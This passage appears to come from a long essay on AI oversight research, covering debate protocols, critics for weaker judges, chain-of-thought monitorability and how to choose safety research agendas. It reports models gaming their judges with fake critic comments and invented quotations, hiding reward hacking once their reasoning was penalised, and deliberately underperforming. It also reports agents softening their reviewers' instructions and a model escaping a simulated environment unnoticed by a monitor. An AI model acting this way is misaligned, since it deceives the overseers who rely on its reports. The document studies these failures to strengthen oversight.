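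The opponent knows that one claim is false but can only guess which. If it picks a true one, it loses. If it picks the false one, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again. The opponent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of following the error through all five rounds.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, since a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. Their physics debates worried them more, because they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. They did this by choosing subclaims that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and would each have about a 50 percent chance of being true if it were wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten all hold is about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains errors,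 but even the debater who made it doesn't know where they are.

Honest arguments can look much the same. One honest argument tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident of a claim to favour the honest side. In both cases, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says one probably exists, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

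Experts often learn things from long experience that they could not prove to a layperson step by step, and models probably learn such things in training. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believed many important decisions have no such argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

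Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small initial reward to the extent that Bob's probability supports her answer.
2. Alice divides her argument into subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
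3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. Alice divides that subclaim in turn, and Bob estimates the new pieces. If his new estimates imply that the old one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
5. The last round uses a human judgment in place of Bob's new estimates. The possible rewards grow with every round, so this one counts most.

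In the example of the primes, Bob runs the quick test and gives a probability of almost zero that the number is prime. He then says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor and that all ten are equally likely, so each of Alice's claims is true with probability 0.9. If Alice picks a claim and says this is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. On average she gets

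0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She can do better only if she knows something about where the factor is, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

The main theorem depends on a property called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For a debate with *d* rounds of division, the theorem guarantees two things:

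- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however much computing power Bob has.
- For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most P/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η can be as small as Bob's computing power allows.

Honesty therefore earns more reward than lying, and if training settles into the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. However, the second guarantee requires Bob to do an amount of computation that includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so practical debates would need small divisions. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof uses the correct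 answers to construct him, so real training would have to find him some other way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a drug that two thirds of studies support. If 200 out of 300 trials favour iron tablets, 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A proof with 200 steps has a ρ of 200 if a single wrong step breaks it.

If Alice can find only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. The method is safe but useless for that question, because it can't distinguish her honest argument from an obfuscated one. This leaves part of the 2020 problem unsolved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and debating only those that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody yet knows how many practical questions have stable arguments. The definition was also hard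 to get right, and a July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem that three new co-authors found.

### A safety case for a research agent

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute shows what debate would have to achieve in practice. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this sketch, the system is a trained agent, somewhat better than people at AI research, that might sabotage its developers' work by producing false results. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

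The case makes four claims:

1. Debate training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the agent's answers are mostly correct.
3. Further training during use prevents the error rate from rising.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

A model could undermine the first claim by never trying certain good arguments, so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and her co-authors don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. They expect one of the hardest parts to be the second claim's requirement that judges make no large systematic errors. With recursion, a dishonest debater might also use one word in two senses on different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would miss it. The fourth claim excludes any use in which a single mistake could be disastrous. Buhl and her co-authors conclude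 that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind.

### Critics for weaker judges

In experiments up to 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, but the results were mixed when debaters and judges had the same information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the second case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

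The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The last column of the table shows how much debate changed macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
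| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate did not help the second pairing, even though it has a larger gap in solving ability than the first, so a stronger debater was not enough. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

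Where debate worked, it reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat it. Removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. A single critique also requires less computation than a full debate, but this result supports ordinary code review more than it supports following an argument tree through many exchanges.

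### Training with a critic

A model that trains against a judge has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. A weaker model with fixed weights judged its solutions without an answer key.

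Without a critic, the solver soon learned to deceive the judge. Its most common method was to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If six of eight sampled verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the real answers. The difference at the peak is small. It matters more that accuracy then stayed high with a critic but fell without one, because developers with no answer key couldn't have known when to stop training.

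The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Prompting it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded for defeating the solver. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will usually end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them.

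In another experiment, the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell rapidly. Dividing an answer into readable steps evidently doesn't protect a judge if no critic challenges them.

### People as judges

The original proposal relied on human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a little-known technology, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

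Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one of the two answers, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting worked best, raising the share from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. People evidently can correct false beliefs by reading a debate, but guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 percent is a weak basis for supervising a system that knows more than its judges.

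Results with model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar models, minority judges that started with the correct belief yielded to the majority more often than those that started with a false one. In diverse panels, minority judges that started with a false belief yielded more often.

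Judges' random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long training run, but more debates won't remove systematic mistakes, because models will learn to make any false claim that judges consistently accept.

### Work that is hard to check

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need them to measure accuracy. Debate is most needed for questions without known answers, such as which research direction to choose. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his group had made little progress on hard tasks of this kind, despite focusing on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the examples for which the group had reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, which would have left its methods little to improve.

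In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes similar trouble in everyday use. He reports that a separate copy of a model often gives a reasonable review of another copy's work in straightforward cases. On harder tasks, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewers exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could look better than honest ones. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews.

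These failures matter for the safety case, in which an agent also submits a paper for other systems to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that having AI agents do alignment research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

Greenblatt told Transformer in 2026 (*No, alignment isn't solved*) that basic forms of *scalable oversight*, methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, had worked better than he expected. He also said that developers had put less effort into them than he had hoped, and that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

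There is little public evidence that leading companies use debate to train the models they release. Google DeepMind's experiment covered only mathematics, and the researchers call it an early step. Training in the experiment was also slower to reach its best accuracy, which is one reason for companies to hesitate. It was slower because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable and devote about half of each batch to the critic.

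## Readable reasoning inside trained models

Debate and claim-by-claim checking test an agent's finished work. Overseers can often also read the text a trained agent wrote while producing that work. In the iron review, the model's chain of thought might record why it restarted with a narrower search. This text now partly serves the purpose of the logged messages between calls, although no programmer planned its steps.

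Korbak (2025) recalls in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that people in the field once believed agents would be black boxes that reason in long lists of numbers, so overseers could judge them only by their behaviour. He considers it lucky that their reasoning is readable instead.

### Why hard reasoning ends up in the text

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Suppose, as a simplification, that a network has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The network needs at least ten passes to solve it, and it has to write down nine intermediate results so that later passes can continue from them.

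A model can solve easy problems in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. Its chain of thought can therefore be relied on to show only the reasoning that is too long to do silently. Any other reasoning appears there because the model tends to write it out, and training can change that tendency.

### Readable, faithful and monitorable

Three properties of a chain of thought are easy to confuse. It is *readable* if people can follow it, *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and *monitorable* if it reveals what an overseer needs to know.

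The cases below are invented and return to the task of counting iron trials. A leaked key gives the answer as 14, and an overseer wants to know whether the agent used the key.

| What the model writes | What happened | Readable | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I sorted the trials by year and counted 14." | It copied 14 from the key | Yes | No | No |
| "ct 13, ky 14, ky" | It counted 13, then used the key | Barely | Yes | Only if the overseer can decode it |
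| "I counted 14. The key has 14 too, so I'll rely on that." | It opened the key, but its own count settled the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I sorted the trials by year and counted 14." | It did so, and also typed the user's name and illness into a public search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes for the key, no for privacy |

Monitorability depends on what the monitor is trying to detect. In the last case, the agent didn't need to reason to leak the user's details, so a faithful account of its counting doesn't mention them. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers have to establish faithfulness and monitorability separately.

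The monitor is usually another model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this monitoring fails. The text may omit the relevant information, it may present it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. Omission is the hardest to repair because a better monitor can't recover missing information.

### Tests with hints

Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model mentions the hint.

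From a well-known 2025 test, Anthropic concluded that what reasoning models write doesn't always show what influenced their answers. Their reasoning mentioned the hints they had used in only 25 to 39 percent of cases, according to Foxxe Labs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reported a larger test of 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It covered 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In 0.5 percent it did the reverse, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither place. In the remaining 32.3 percent, it must have mentioned the hint in both. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found about a third of the cases, while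 someone who also read the reasoning would have found 88 percent. The rate varied widely between models and kinds of hint, so the contrast with Anthropic's lower figures doesn't show that models in general have become more candid.

These hints were also easy to use, since a model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing out any reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models on harder hints, which they first had to decode, for instance by multiplying long numbers or solving a logic puzzle. When decoding requires written work, that work appears in the text. More surprisingly, the models tended to write out their reasoning even when they could have decoded the hint silently, unless they had been told to conceal it.

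### Penalising the text

In 2025, OpenAI tried penalising a model in training when its chain of thought revealed bad behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first showed that a model could detect reward hacking in programming tasks by reading another model's chain of thought. This worked far better than looking at actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it was reading. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. With too much of this pressure, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing its intention in its chain of thought.

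A small calculation with the leaked answer key shows why. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the monitor subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions the key, and honest counting gives the right answer a quarter of the time. The average rewards are:

- honest counting: 0.25
- copying the key and writing about it: 1 − 1 = 0
- copying the key and not writing about it: 1

The penalty makes open copying a worse choice than honest work, as intended, but it makes silent copying the best choice. A developer who looked only at the monitor's reports would conclude that the copying had stopped.

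This result puts chain-of-thought monitoring in conflict with one reading of Ought's advice, because monitoring relies on developers not grading the reasoning, and step rewards grade it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training that rewards only outcomes puts no direct pressure on the model to hide anything in its chain of thought. He says OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect it from such pressure, because a company has reasons to tidy up any text its customers see.

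Developers have accidentally broken this rule. OpenAI found that it had graded chains of thought in some training runs, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused him. Anthropic made a similar mistake. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, suggests that this might be a reason Claude models had long had more control over their reasoning text than OpenAI's models.

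### A fragile opportunity

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Several of them, including Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on or argued about the older proposals. The researchers accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and recommended it as an addition to other methods. They also asked developers to consider how their design and training decisions would affect how well reasoning could be monitored.

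OpenAI built a set of tests to track the property. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some add a hint and ask whether the monitor can tell that it mattered. Others ask which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its program contains a hack. The score, defined in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is

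g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 80 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no harmless cases. OpenAI found most leading models fairly monitorable. Scores rose as models wrote longer chains of thought, and monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

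In March 2026 OpenAI reported an encouraging result about *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request. Researchers asked models, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters or without certain words. Models were bad at this, and got worse with more training after the initial phase on text. Models that fail at such simple tasks probably can't keep secrets out of their reasoning.

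### The measurements of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, changed that picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by both OpenAI and AISI:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about its reasoning text that the model followed, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
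| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of competition maths it solved half the time without written working, in human time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row matters most for safety because it measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a later AISI report puts the figure at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

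In OpenAI's ordinary tests, where nobody asked the model to conceal anything, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed for longer texts but did not always close. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion, so the text was readable but not faithful. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

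OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave without being noticed. Monitors given only its reasoning missed much of the misbehavior, while those also given its actions caught far more. Deliberate underperformance on tests was the hardest to detect, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this reliably.

One experiment supports the argument from limited layers. OpenAI gave the models a secret maths problem to solve during a programming job, choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Neither model solved one without the monitor noticing. OpenAI takes this to mean that the risk is largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help a model misbehave without revealing the plan, just as a conspirator might use a notebook only to note down train times. The objection seems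 right, because the monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which is easy to recognise, whereas a harmful plan may consist mostly of steps that look like ordinary work.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. But as 凤凰网 reports, recent models still have difficulty keeping specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave such content out without being instructed to.

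Monitoring actions alone may not make up for the loss of readable reasoning. In AISI's least protected simulated test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting an actions-only monitor in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. The rate for earlier models was below 15 percent. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off.

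### Odd language and hidden vectors

Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even when developers don't intend it to. Pachocki points out that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary they are trying to keep between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. The same weights also produce the graded answer and the ungraded reasoning, so habits learned for one may carry over to the other.

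A model's reasoning can also drift away from plain English even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. When training rewards only the final result, nothing keeps the reasoning in good English, and shorter notes take less compute. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models. People can generally follow it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, and preliminary evidence suggests that its reasoning gets harder to read late in a long task. The codelike second line in the table of invented cases exaggerates this drift.

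The most serious threat to readable reasoning is *latent reasoning*, in which a model passes its internal vectors (the lists of numbers it computes with) back into itself instead of writing words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes training a second model to translate this reasoning into text. Developers would still have to show that the text was faithful to the first model's reasoning.

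A milder form, called *recurrent depth*, runs some layers several times before the model writes each token. If a 100-layer network ran 50 of its layers three times and the rest once, it could do 200 steps per token. A 1,000-step calculation would then need four written intermediate results, instead of the nine needed when every layer runs once. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth. OpenAI considers its effect on monitorability minimal so far, but the commentary expresses doubt that greater intelligence alone explains such a sharp drop in monitorability.

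OpenAI has since studied the causes more generally. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. These findings are more worrying than an accident in one training run would be, since companies are unlikely to give up better prediction.

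Two papers from October 2026 give some reason for hope. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a training objective that makes reasoning more faithful and more informative to monitors, though nobody knows whether the gains last through further training. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet established whether greater controllability lowers monitorability in practice.

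### What developers have promised

OpenAI's public commitments are conditional. In April 2026 it wrote that it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. In Astra's system card, it says it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not state the limit, and it allows for monitoring by other means, such as reading a network's internal activity. Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with 40 others, now describes OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

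The industry's shared norms are less strict. Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) publishing evaluations and, "all else equal", not training chains of thought to look nice. Reporting may become more regular in Europe, where developers file reports with the AI Office under the EU's code of practice, as Constantin explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, found that no company reported all four of the indicators it looked for: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the reasoning helps them.

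Outsiders often can't check a model's reasoning for themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to the customer, while OpenAI provides only summaries. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 percent of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

A drop in monitorability also weakens other safety evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but if the monitor relies on reasoning that now reveals less, some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

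### How much of the older argument returns

The safety argument for composed systems had four premises, and readable reasoning partly restores two of them. Premise 1 was that a single short call can't plan a long deception. A trained agent can plan for hours, but for now it has to do its longest reasoning in text. This protection is weakening, because the mathematics that models can do without writing out their reasoning has grown from problems that take a human a few minutes to problems that take more than half an hour.

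Premise 2, that people can read whatever passes from one step to the next, also applies here in a weaker form. In the chain of ten calls, call 10 receives only the message. Within a single run of a transformer, later tokens also draw on the internal results computed for earlier ones, so more than the written words is carried forward.

Premise 3 relied on isolating the parts, but each step in a chain of thought can draw on everything before it. A mistaken assumption or an unwanted aim in one step can therefore influence all the later steps. In 2023, Anthropic found that a model's reasoning became more faithful when it answered subquestions in separate contexts, which suggests that isolating the parts has some value.

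Readable reasoning does not restore premise 4, the absence of joint training, and joint training also shapes what the model tends to write down. Leaving the text ungraded removes one reason it might become misleading, but gives no assurance about the aims that training has produced.

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning has a good chance of noticing a plan that requires long written reasoning and looks suspicious, as long as training has not taught the model to omit it. This helps catch reward hacking and investigate incidents. It gives much less protection against a capable model that has a reason to hide its aims, which is the case that short, narrow calls were supposed to rule out.

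## Choosing safety research when the architecture may change

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only while models do their long reasoning in text, so a change in design could make years of research on it much less useful. Many other safety agendas are also *architecture bets*, meaning that their value depends on how developers build future AI. "Architecture" here includes the layout of the network, the training method, and the division of work between components.

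Ought and Conjecture bet that composed systems could compete. Researchers who improve the safety training of today's language models are also betting that the current leading architecture will stay ahead.

### Results that outlast a design

An agenda usually produces several results, and some of them may be useful even if its bet on an architecture fails. A proof checker works no matter which system wrote the proof, which is partly why ARIA could keep its tools when it changed direction. METR's time horizons can compare any systems that attempt the same tasks. The theorem about prover-estimator debate covers any two players that meet its conditions. But Conjecture's programming language was useful only to people who wanted to write AI systems as readable programs.

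Some results transfer to new architectures less well than they seem to. For example, OpenAI's monitorability scores can be computed only for systems that produce reasoning text, and a theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two agendas. Agenda A develops tools for composed systems. It is worth 10, in arbitrary units, if composed systems prevail and 1 if trained agents do. Agenda B develops a way to check finished work and is worth 4 in either case. If composed systems prevail with probability *p*, the expected value of A is

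10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*.

This exceeds 4 only if *p* is above one third. A researcher who puts *p* at 20 percent should choose B, because A is then worth 2.8.

The researcher could also redesign A so that more of it transfers. Suppose some of its tools can check a trained agent's output, raising A's value in the unfavourable case from 1 to 3. A's expected value becomes 3 + 7*p*, and A is the better choice whenever *p* is above one seventh, or about 14 percent. At the same forecast of 20 percent, A is now worth 4.4 and becomes the better choice.

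### Steering which architecture wins

So far, *p* has been a fact about the world that the researcher can only estimate. But good tools for composed systems might persuade more developers to build them. If work on A raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.2 + *d*, its value is

1 + 9 × (0.2 + *d*) = 2.8 + 9*d*,

which exceeds 4 if *d* is more than about 13 percentage points. Very few research groups could expect to have that much influence.

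The case for steering is stronger if composed systems would make the world safer regardless of who had worked on them. Let W be this extra benefit. It adds *d* × W to the value of Agenda A, so if W is 50, the agenda's value is 2.8 + 59*d* and it needs to raise the probability by only about 2 percentage points. But if better composed systems mainly brought dangerous capabilities sooner, W could be negative, and influence would count against the agenda.

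Ought's experience suggests that even 2 points is a lot for a small organisation to expect. People who believe in an architecture are also likely to overestimate their influence on its success. A researcher who prefers A only because of a large *d* should therefore be able to name the developers who might change their plans and explain why they would.

Policy may have more influence than tools, and Conjecture's Connor Leahy eventually turned to it. In a February 2026 survey, people working on existential risk could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research. The respondents were all attending one invitation-based event, and one critic thought the organisers had selected people with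 similar views.

### Hedging and concentrated bets

A researcher can hedge by choosing work like agenda B. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* calls such work "robustly good approaches", meaning that it seems useful in many scenarios and doesn't depend on AI developing in one particular way. Its example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

Interpretability is a less complete hedge than this suggests. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, performs a computation mathematically equivalent to an implicit form of attention, the transformer's central operation. They still had to adapt existing transformer tools to use them on Mamba. Methods have also gone out of favour without a change of architecture. According to *The Story So Far* (2026), attempts to use one family of techniques for practical tasks such as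 lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, and researchers gave up hope of a "One True Technique".

A whole field can hedge in another way, by having different groups make different concentrated bets. Suppose there are ten groups, and trained agents prevail with probability 0.8 and composed systems with probability 0.2. Each group has an independent 30 percent chance of solving the safety problem for the architecture it studies, and the solution helps only if that architecture prevails. If all ten study trained agents, the chance that at least one produces a useful solution is

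0.8 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 78 percent.

If seven study trained agents and three study composed systems, it is

0.8 × (1 − 0.7⁷) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 87 percent.

A group that considered only its own chance of success would still choose trained agents, where its chance is 24 percent, over composed systems, where it is 6 percent. If ten groups all made this choice, the field would be worse off. Funders can correct this by asking what an agenda adds to the work already under way.

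The same reasoning favours neglected agendas. Suppose an agenda's total value grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. One more person then adds roughly V/*n*, where V measures the agenda's promise and *n* is its present staff. A newcomer adds 0.56 to an agenda with a V of 2.8 and five people, but 0.008, or 70 times less, to one with a V of 4 and 500 people. But this model applies only if even a little work is useful. An agenda that requires a complete new kind of AI system may produce almost nothing until the system works, and five people may never finish building it.

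Readers of Conjecture's 2023 proposal for cognitive emulation argued about this. One wrote that a small organisation creates value by producing components that others can transfer or add to their own work, as Conjecture had done with its interpretability research. This reader saw cognitive emulation as disconnected from everyone else's work, and so thought it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

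Another reader replied that people mostly don't know how to solve alignment, so a proposal deserves credit for being very different from the others and not obviously bad. This reader liked research that would either achieve little or succeed spectacularly, arguing that almost everyone neglects such research and that many of the best results come from it.

A third thought Conjecture had started about seven years too late to compete. The reply was that a rival human genome project also started nearly seven years after the first, used a completely different technology and finished at about the same time.

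Conjecture's closure does not settle the argument, because a bet can be good even if it has only a 5 percent chance of success. The first reader's advice has held up well in another respect. A group making a long bet can publish usable parts along the way, but Conjecture kept so much secret that others got very few.

### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano described the opposite bet in November 2016. He used *prosaic AGI* to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, perhaps by using existing learning methods with much more computing power. *Prosaic alignment* is the attempt to make such systems safe, so it is a bet on whatever architecture is current.

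Christiano needed only a modest probability for his argument. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent and gave several reasons to make it the largest focus of alignment research:

- Researchers can start at once, because they can already write down roughly what the system would look like. If the likeliest design has a 25 percent chance, someone who prepares for it now will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most four times as productive.
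- A different kind of AI would probably still use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would transfer.
- Prosaic AGI is likelier if powerful AI comes soon, which is also when early research matters most. Christiano guessed that an hour of work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years.
- If nobody can align prosaic AGI, people need to learn this early, because they would then have to rely on agreements not to build it.

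The third reason has a large effect. Suppose someone puts the chance of early AI at only 20 percent, but thinks the work would be ten times as valuable in that case. The early case then accounts for (0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), or 71 percent, of the work's expected value. A researcher can therefore reasonably work on current systems while expecting something else to replace them.

The bet has done well so far, since the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks that learn from text and rewards. It was also compatible with an interest in decomposition, as Christiano's own work on iterated amplification shows.

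### What the next shift could break

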